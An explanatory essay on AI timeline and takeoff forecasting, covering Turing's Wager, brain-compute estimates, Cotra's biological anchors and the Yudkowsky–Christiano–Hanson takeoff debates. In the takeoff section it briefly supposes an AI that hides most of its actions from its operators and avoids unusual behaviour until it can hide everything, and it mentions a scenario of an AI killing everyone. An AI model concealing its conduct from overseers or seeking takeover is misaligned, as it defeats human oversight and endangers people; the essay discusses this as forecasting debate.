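Turing raised a different difficulty in 1950, when he answered critics who thought people couldn't be machines because nobody could find the rules that governed their behaviour. He had written a small program that returned a number for any 16-digit number it was given. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried, and he thought even a thousand years would not be enough. Trying every number, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years.

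Later writers called this Turing's Wager and applied it to the brain. If people can't work out a short program by watching what it does, they have little hope of working out a brain that way. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point about recording everything a person sees and does, estimating that a lifetime of recordings would hold less than 2 × 10^14 bits. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so that leaves fewer than two bits for each synapse, and those bits would also have to determine which neurons it connects.

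The data needed to predict a worm's neural activity appears to grow faster than the length of the prediction. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. Reaching 180 steps, a little over two minutes, would require an estimated 30 times more data, from about 8,400 worms.

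Turing's Wager is a strong objection to copying a brain from its behaviour, but a weaker one to emulation, in which researchers would examine the brain's parts directly. Anyone who could read the computer's memory could easily have copied Turing's program. But brain scans don't yet show everything that matters, so researchers still have to infer some of it from recordings.

The Wager also doesn't count against building intelligence in some other way. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody could reconstruct the writers' brains from it. But the model needs only some process that can perform the same task, not the one that produced the text, and there may be a great many such processes.

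### Machines built without a model of the brain

If AI depended on copying the brain, neuroscience should have supplied many of its important ideas. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), Katja Grace asked Potter, a neuroengineer at Georgia Tech, whether it had. Potter found it hard to think of cases where neuroscience had helped with AI's higher-level ideas. He mentioned Rodney Brooks's method of controlling robots, in which sensors trigger actions directly, but he wasn't sure that Brooks had taken it from neuroscience. He thought researchers would probably keep borrowing individual ideas from the brain for AI rather than wait until they understood the brain completely.

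This is one expert's recollection, and it predates modern language models. Artificial neural networks also owe a lot to biology, which supplied their basic idea, even if most of the later improvements came from elsewhere. Potter thought neuroscience could still offer AI a great deal, and he blamed its small contribution partly on a lack of interest. He guessed that about 20 of the roughly 30,000 people who attended the main neuroscience conference wanted to create human-level AI. He was not optimistic about AI either, and expected a robot butler that could pass for human to take more than a hundred years.

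The AI systems built since then are better evidence. Current systems answer expert-level questions in science and write working software, and nobody simulated a brain to make them. Their artificial neurons are usually all of one type, and their wiring doesn't follow that of any animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares AI to glass crystals that imitate the sparkle of a diamond. The difference matters to a neuroscientist who wants to study the brain itself, but not to someone who only wants a machine with similar abilities.

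Existing AI systems can match experts at a wide range of intellectual work without copying a brain, even though their designers lack a full theory of how they do it. At least for the abilities that machines already have, this contradicts the premise that people who lack a theory have to copy a brain.

Defenders of the strong claim can reply that no such system yet matches all of human ability. The claim was about general intelligence, so success at even most tasks doesn't refute it. Perhaps the remaining abilities, which may include the long-term memory storage that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, depend on something engineers won't find until they copy the brain.

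Some abilities may still require a simulated brain, but that is a much smaller claim than the original argument made. Its defenders would need to explain why memory, for example, requires simulation when language and vision did not. Even if engineers had to learn from the brain how to store memories, they might need only one idea from neuroscience, which they could test in an ordinary neural network. The claim that simulation is necessary would become more plausible if AI systems kept failing at the same few abilities for many years, despite growing compute and many different designs.

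## Does matching the brain's computing power date human-level AI?

Engineers may not have to copy a brain, but many forecasters have used its computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. They estimate how much calculation a brain does, then extend the trend in computer hardware to find the year when it matches that amount.

### Dates from the brain's speed

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated when supercomputers would match the brain's computing power. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Moravec's estimate for the brain, based on the retina, was 10^14, which is 67 times as much, or about six doublings. Supercomputers would reach that speed in 2004 if speeds doubled every year and in about 2007 if they doubled every 18 months. Bostrom gave a range of 2004 to 2008. He also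 estimated the brain's speed at 10^17 by counting synapses and assuming a signal rate of 100 per second, which moved the dates to between 2015 and 2024.

A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain shifts the predicted date by only 3.3 doublings of computing power, or three to five years, so estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 still give dates within 10 or 15 years of each other. But if builders lack something other than hardware, the date could be wrong by any amount.

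| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Hardware date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Supercomputers by 2010 | Early: an IBM machine did 2.6 × 10^14 in 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Supercomputers by about 2008 | Early: the same IBM machine |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Home computers before 2030 | Early: graphics cards under $1,000 now do this at low precision |
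| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | Supercomputers, 2015–2024 | On time: Fugaku did 4 × 10^17 in 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computers by about 2023 | Late: $1,000 still buys less |

Kurzweil's date comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected the same power to cost one cent by about 2037. That is a 100,000-fold fall in 14 years, so the price would have to halve every ten months.

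The hardware forecasts did well, except for Kurzweil's. Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware, but how much this counts against each forecaster depends on what he predicted. Scott Alexander, a blogger quoted in the archive page *Hans Moravec*, says that Moravec's 1988 book predicted human-level AI by 2010. Others who went back to the book say Moravec expected human-equivalent power on a personal computer in about 2028. But Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, did write that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

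Moravec also misjudged how much people would spend on AI. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected AI research to wait for cheap machines, but companies now train models on clusters of 100,000 expensive chips.

Bostrom treated software as a separate problem. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods by 2012, and they still don't. He also thought that backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network's connections, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used it to train networks with many billions of connections. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50% and had only meant to set out the case for it. In *Taking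 Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he also answered a critic who thought he was using processing speed to define intelligence, saying that he was only estimating the hardware needed to replicate human thought.

It is too early to judge Kurzweil's main forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly predicted that AI will match people at everything by 2029.

### From running a brain to training one

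Forecasts based on the brain's speed leave out the computation needed to produce a mind. In 1988 this seemed a small omission. Programmers wrote chess programs by hand, adjusted them a little, and ran them. Nobody yet knew how to train networks with many layers, so hardly anyone expected that training a system would take millions of times more computation than running it.

Moravec had seen part of this by 1998. He expected manufacturers to process training examples on computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power, then copy the results into many robots. But he didn't account for this in his predicted dates. Such a computer would do 10^17 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year.

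The simplest way to estimate training computation from biology is to treat growing up as the training run. Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs around 10^24 FLOP by age 30. The table compares this with estimates for several AI models, including one for GPT-4 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI.

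| Training run | FLOP | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 (image recognition) | 5 × 10^17 | 1/2,000,000 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 (Google DeepMind's language model) | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| 100,000 current chips at full speed for 100 days | 9 × 10^26 | 900 |

In 2020, GPT-3 used a third of 10^24 FLOP, an estimate of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so someone who assumed that human-level AI required 10^24 FLOP would have forecast it for about 2021. GPT-4 later used 20 times that amount and was still not human-level, scoring only 27% on the test of ten cognitive abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues.

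If Carlsmith's best guess is right, this refutes the idea that a lifetime's worth of compute is enough with whatever learning method is available. If the brain instead does 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of his synapse range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP and GPT-4 used only a fifth of that. The idea could then still be right, but it is getting harder to defend because the largest clusters can now exceed 10^26 FLOP too.

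GPT-4 does not rule out the possibility that some method could produce human-level ability from 10^24 FLOP. People are evidence that such a method exists, but a baby's brain starts with a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the lifetime figure doesn't include that process. The comparison is also unfair to GPT-4 in that some of its training compute went toward a breadth of knowledge that no adult has. The model could answer questions on law, chemistry and medicine in dozens of languages.

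### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, and tried to account for how little anyone knew about the training requirement. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky described transformative AI in *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". That isn't quite the same as human-level AI, though later writers often treat Cotra's dates as dates for AGI.

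Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes six hypotheses about the compute required, which Cotra called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Nearly all of it took place in tiny worms called nematodes, so the estimate leaves out other animals as negligible. The genome anchor assumes a network that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and that is trained by a process somewhat like evolution.

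The other three anchors begin with a neural network about as powerful as a brain and use scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. They differ in what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is how long the network has to run before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for a year.

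Yudkowsky, a critic of the report, quoted it as assuming about 10^16 FLOP per second for the network and 10^13 training steps. If each step takes one second of running time, the total is 10^16 × 10^13 × 1 = 10^29 FLOP. If each takes an hour, the total is 3,600 times larger. The table uses these figures and leaves out Cotra's adjustments and the wide range she put around each anchor.

| Anchor | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
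|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 |
| Neural network, one-second horizon | 10^29 |
| Neural network, one-hour horizon | 4 × 10^32 |
| Genome | 10^33 |
| Neural network, one-year horizon | 3 × 10^36 |
| Evolution | 10^41 to 10^45, depending on the account |

The anchors span at least 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends on how they are weighted. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra put 65% of the weight on the three neural-network anchors, including 30% on the medium-horizon one. The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors shared another 25%. The remaining 10% went to the possibility that all six were much too low.

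To turn this into dates, Cotra projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much companies would be willing to spend. The median was around 2050. Her abstract gives 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100, while other accounts give 2050 or 2053. In 2022 she brought her median forward to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the report.

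### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, replied in 2021 with an invented dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He thought they were all wrong to date human-level AI by the brain's computing power. Brains and computers use computation so differently, he argued, that the amount a brain needs is almost no help in estimating how much the first human-level AI will need. They also use energy differently, which is why nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, the power a brain runs on.

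In his view the date depends on the available hardware, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only for the available hardware. He expected the required hardware to keep falling and the available hardware to keep rising until there was enough, but he didn't think anyone could say when that would happen.

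Cotra's model had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to the past, where it seemed to imply that someone with only pre-2017 methods could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the compute. He found this absurd. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him. They estimate from fitted curves that the older LSTM networks need tens to hundreds of times as much compute as Transformers to perform equally well at around GPT-2's scale.

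His prediction about the existing method was less successful. He mostly suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have changed a good deal since then, including how they train models to reason, but they still use large Transformers and get better results from more compute.

His argument also seemed inconsistent. If biological estimates are uninformative, they can't show that Cotra's date was too late, yet he said it was. In the dialogue he admits that there is "some justice" in this complaint and separates the two claims. He says that we can learn very little from the anchors, and that he has other reasons to expect AI sooner. One is that researchers look for more efficient methods, so if the current method would take until the 2050s, someone would probably find a better one first.

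### The replies

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful, for the reason given in the title of his reply to sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. A forecaster can doubt every anchor and still learn something from the range. If even the compute needed to repeat evolution became affordable, it would be surprising if human-level AI took much longer.

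This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because an upper limit requires only that at least one of the routes needing a lot of computing power would work, not that machines use calculation as brains do. But the top of the range may not be a true upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that anyone who repeated evolution on a computer would have to simulate the animals' environment too. Cotra's total covers only the calculation in their nervous systems. A rich enough environment could take much more computing power than the text or simple video games that developers had used for training, and nobody knows how rich it would have to be.

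The low end of the range is an even weaker limit. Yudkowsky was confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that needs less computation than a brain, and Carlsmith's estimate doesn't rule this out.

In 2026, Alexander judged the method more favorably than Yudkowsky had. He wrote that the feared change of paradigm hadn't come, and that AI had improved mainly through more compute and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed. He also found that the choice of anchors had mattered less than the critics thought. The very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He allowed that this might have been luck. He also credited Yudkowsky for arguing that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone replaced it.

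### The number that was wrong

Alexander now thinks Cotra's date was about 20 years too late. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with the rates in Cotra's report and in a 2023 update by Tom Davidson. Davidson's update added AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both forecasts were fairly close on spending and the price of computing. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI put at 200%. At Epoch AI's rate, efficiency tripled every year instead of growing 1.3-fold, and over five years the difference compounds to a factor of about 65.

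Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on transformative AI. According to Alexander, later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

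A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate of effective compute matters. Suppose effective training compute has to grow by a factor of 10^12 from its 2020 level. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, which would take about 22 years and give a date of 2042. The measured rate was 10.7-fold, which would take less than 12 years and give 2032. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the growth of physical compute in Epoch AI's data, so one of the figures may be a mistake. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's full model, the result was 2030.

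Alexander notes that 2030 fits what people in the field now expect. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't test the method, because those people have been watching the same trends. The repaired forecast also depends on the threefold figure for algorithmic progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of this gain depends on scale, slower growth in compute would delay the date by more than the hardware trend alone suggests.

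Other critics had noticed this weakness before the data came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a very elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

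### What forecasters still use

Like Cotra, forecasters still project effective compute and ask how long companies can keep increasing their spending. But they have mostly stopped using the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. Many now extend measured trends in what AI systems can do, particularly the length of the tasks they complete.

"Horizon" means different things in Cotra's report and in the measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Cotra's horizon is how long a model must run during training before anyone can tell whether a change helped, while METR's is how long a task takes a skilled person. Alexander, who traces the popularity of time horizons to Cotra's report, argues that METR's measurements have ruled out her shortest horizon, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. But language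 models get much of their training from predicting one word at a time, and they can go on to do work that takes people hours. If anything, this suggests that short training horizons can produce more capable systems than Cotra expected.

The short-horizon anchor may only now be testable. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, just above the 10^29 in the table for a one-second horizon. Cotra's range for that anchor was wide, so the absence of undisputed human-level AI this year would be only weak evidence against it.

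A forecast from task lengths also needs a target. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI systems would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months before they could seriously speed up their own development. No measurement of a brain supports that guess, but people can watch AI systems approach the target. As with Bostrom's estimates of the brain, fast exponential growth turns even a large error in the target into a small error in the date.

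## Why have many forecasters expected gradual progress?

Forecasts that extend a trend, such as the rise in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, assume that progress won't suddenly leap ahead of the trend. People have defended this assumption with arguments from economics, the way innovation works and the history of technology. The most persistent critic of these arguments has been Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson in 2008 and Christiano in 2021.

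### Weaker versions come first

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* started the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. Christiano argues that slightly worse AIs will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will change the world almost as much. Developers also have a financial reason to build the weaker AI. If a company could raise some amount of money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits for six months.

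Christiano also defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the 3% starting rate he mentions, at which output takes about 23 years to double. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, which would make Christiano's slow takeoff a moderate one. Christiano has put the chance of a one-year doubling with no earlier four-year doubling at about 30%.

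Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of a technology come first but doubts that they have nearly as much effect, because a technology that lacks only one component can still be almost useless. He points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but not prototypes that flew 80% slower. Similarly, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

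His more worrying example is an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators. It would expect to get caught if it acted against them, so it does nothing unusual. The operators never see a smaller version of what it will do once it can hide everything.

Yudkowsky also thinks laws and institutions limit how much weaker AI can change the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if design is no longer the main delay. Good self-driving software doesn't help much either if regulators keep the cars off the road.

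Christiano responds to the missing component argument by arguing that developers will be trying to make AI useful. If an ability is extremely valuable, they will give up speed or spend more money to get it early, even in a poor form. AI Impacts illustrates this with guns. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second, and manufacturers had only reached 100. They would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly rise despite the jump in bullet speed.

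AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also works only if manufacturers know the threshold exists. They won't pay extra to reach 500 metres per second if they think the last metre per second is worth no more than the one before it. Similarly, AI developers may not know which missing component matters most.

### Many small innovations

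Hanson's case for gradual progress depends on how much innovations differ in value. The wiki page *Lumpiness* explains that he calls a field lumpy if a few things matter a lot, instead of many small things adding up. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he cites a large body of research that finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. If AI is similar, each discovery gives the team that makes it only a small lead, whereas one very valuable discovery might put a team far ahead. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that organisms and industries improve through many small things, and that intelligence probably does too.

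Suppose an economy's output is the sum of 100 equal parts. If one part suddenly grows tenfold, the whole economy grows by only 9%. *AGI continues default trends* uses similar reasoning to explain why aircraft improved in a sudden jump but the world economy and computers never have. Bottlenecks also limit how much improving one part can improve the whole. *Why AI may not foom* imagines a programmer who spends 5% of her time looking through her code. A tool that cut this time to zero would make her only about 5% faster.

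But a large number of parts isn't enough to support the case for smooth progress, because the parts' effects can multiply. If an AI's ability were the product of several factors, a tenfold gain in one would make the whole ten times greater. *Why AI may not foom* itself suggests that human intelligence may be the product of factors such as processing speed, neuron density and the quality of people's mental methods.

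The history of language models partly supports each side. Yudkowsky named the Transformer as a possible example of a single key insight, and it seems to have produced most of the gain from better algorithms. But most of that gain came gradually, as compute grew.

Christiano makes a narrower version of Hanson's claim. In another part of his exchange with Yudkowsky, he says that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, and that this pattern is very strong in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. The more people have already searched an area, the less likely they are to have all missed something easy and valuable. The argument still allows for jumps in small fields that few people have searched.

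### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the importance of a few deep insights comes from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Natural selection can't have added very many genes since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans can build nuclear power plants, and chimpanzees can't build even part of one. Evolution selected our ancestors for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, but the same brains could also do physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Yudkowsky infers that a small improvement to a design for intelligence can make it work across far more subjects.

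Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. Evolution changes animals fairly smoothly in whatever it selects for, but other traits can change suddenly as a side effect. If someone had bred chimpanzees for their ability to do useful work, there might have been a long series of animals that were somewhat worse at it than people. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to improve more smoothly.

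Yudkowsky considers this an argument from ignorance, because the difference between evolution and engineering shows only that AI might follow a smoother path than brains did. He thinks the sudden change in humans reveals something about intelligence itself, whatever evolution was selecting for. If a compact general ability exists, engineers could find it too.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual brains. AI Impacts suggests that innovations such as language may make groups of humans vastly more intelligent than groups of chimpanzees, though individual humans may not be vastly more intelligent than individual chimpanzees. *Why AI may not foom* points out that hunter-gatherers have the same brains as other people but can't design modern machines without a modern education. Hanson thinks that language and cultural evolution came from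 several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture.

A jump is still possible under an explanation based on culture. A comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture. If not, our ancestors crossed a fairly sharp threshold when they became able to build on each other's knowledge, and AI systems might cross one too.

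This is a single case, and people disagree about what caused it. The example makes it hard to claim that small changes in a mind always have small effects. But it is much weaker evidence about how long AI developers would take to cross the gap, because a change that looks instant in the history of life can take thousands of years.

### Smooth inputs and diminishing returns

AI also needs compute, money and researchers, which have all grown quickly but fairly steadily. These inputs have diminishing returns, as the scaling laws for language models show.

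Diminishing returns can greatly slow a field's progress, because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first. If each doubling in the quality of their software takes twice as much work as the last, a team of fixed size that makes the first doubling in one year will need two years for the second and four for the third. The first four doublings will take 15 years, and the fifth will take another 16. In practice, compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, have improved slowly. *Why AI may not foom* cites an estimate that compiler research from about 1970 to 2001 made typical programs between 3.3 and 8.1 times faster, which works out at roughly 4% to 7% a year.

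Smooth inputs can still produce an abrupt change if they cross a threshold. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of further splits caused by each split is k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

Suppose that 1,000 atoms split at the start. After 10,000 generations, only two or three would be splitting if k were 0.9994, compared with about 400,000 if k were 1.0006. The two values differ by little more than a tenth of one percent, and Fermi's team could have moved from the lower to the higher by adding a few more bricks of uranium or pulling out a control rod. At the higher value, neutron activity in the reactor doubled every two minutes, so it would have grown about a billionfold in an hour if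 nobody had stopped it.

Yudkowsky thinks that AI research could cross a similar threshold once AI systems can improve themselves, and most of the argument depends on how strong the feedback would be. *Why AI may not foom* objects that the example doesn't show how fast AI would improve, because the two-minute doubling time comes from the behavior of neutrons. An AI that doubled its own ability every ten years would also have crossed the threshold, but its progress would look quite gradual.

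Aircraft crossed a more ordinary kind of threshold, the range needed to cross the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aircraft gained speed and range for the next 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. In 1919 one crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

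Anyone tracking the range of aircraft could have predicted this jump. A threshold is therefore a problem mainly for forecasters who follow only the final measure, such as the fastest crossing, or who don't know what the threshold is. An AI system might similarly become more reliable every year but be of little use for unsupervised work until its mistakes were rare enough.

### How often technology jumps

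AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology to find out how common jumps are. Its researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and asked the public for more. According to Discover, they offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example.

AI Impacts measured the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. In its example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would normally have taken 100 years, so the technology arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was worth at least 100. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record couldn't plausibly be a continuation of it.

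By this standard, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one moderate or large jump, and 12 had a jump that was both large and robust. The ten events mentioned earlier caused all of the large, robust jumps, and the table shows six of them.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
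| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

Many famous inventions are not on the list. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths, which were already falling, and particle accelerators improved smoothly. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, in chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years' worth of progress.

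On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would give a particular measure about a 2% chance of one in the next 20 years. But across 20 unrelated measures, the chance of at least one jump in that time would be about 33%. Though rare, these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower than the rate they found. But some of the trends cover thousands of years with very few records, and most of the jumps happened after 1800, so the modern rate may be higher. When AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps, it called the base rate extremely low. After the fuller study, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

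The results also depend on what people choose to measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive but weren't clearly cheaper for the same effect. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and perhaps nobody had wanted such a gun before.

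How far ahead of the trend an advance seems also depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, was about 400 years early if ship sizes normally grow linearly or exponentially. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that was the real trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

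This pattern supports Christiano's view. Measures of a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. People care more about whether a ship makes money than about how big it is, and the *Great Eastern* was huge but lost money for years. If developers mostly try to make AI valuable, its value may rise smoothly even if some of its abilities jump.

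Sharp changes in the rate of progress make trends harder to extend. They occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change came at the same time as a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is right, a jump is often the start of a faster trend.

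Historical frequencies can give a starting estimate, but they don't settle whether AI belongs with these technologies. *AGI continues default trends* compares AI to the world economy, because both have many interacting parts, and contrasts it with aircraft and nuclear weapons, which rely on fairly simple physical principles. Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear weapons and to the evolution of humans, and accuses Christiano of treating competitive manufacturing as the normal case without saying so. AI Impacts found no convincing argument for treating AI as an exception, but considers the question open.

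### What the two debates predicted

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design would either run out of improvements quickly or "go FOOM", his term for a sudden, runaway gain in ability. Hanson expected progress to come from many small insights, which would spread between companies as people changed jobs and attended conferences. Hanson (2019) notes in *How lumpy AI services?* that Marx and Engels expected a single monopolist to take over each industry.

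Hanson also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this made Hanson's position less relevant, and Christiano became the main defender of gradual progress. Hanson's claim about insights spreading has held up better. Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni found that compute explains most of the differences between leading models, which suggests that no company has kept a decisive secret for long.

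By 2021 the disagreement was more about what the world would look like just before superhuman AI. Christiano expected that people would see AGI coming and invest heavily in it, and that weaker systems would already be transforming the economy. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. In his account, the AI would come from a research project whose prototype was far ahead of anything on sale.

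Christiano's growth test could distinguish between these predictions, but only very late. It also measures economic output, which may lag behind what AI systems can do. Suppose AI abilities improved smoothly for ten years while regulations kept most of them out of use, and output then doubled in a single year. This would count as a fast takeoff under the test, so Yudkowsky could be right about the economy even though AI itself had improved gradually, as Christiano expected.

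### Gradual progress can be fast and dangerous

In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps in height but is still very steep. Davidson's model, which Alexander was reviewing, has no built-in jumps either, but Davidson predicted that AI would take only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

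*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how this could affect the economy. In the example, AI can replace human workers completely, and its output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
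| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. But AI produces only about 1% of the total at the start. Someone who waited until AI produced a quarter of total output before taking it seriously would have about two years left before the economy began doubling annually.

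Many people still think that a gradual takeoff would be safer than a sudden one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, presumably because researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* agrees that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well, but doesn't conclude that it is safer in every way. For example, several groups might have powerful AI at the same time. A safe system would then have to compete with unsafe ones, instead of arriving first and preventing anyone from building them.

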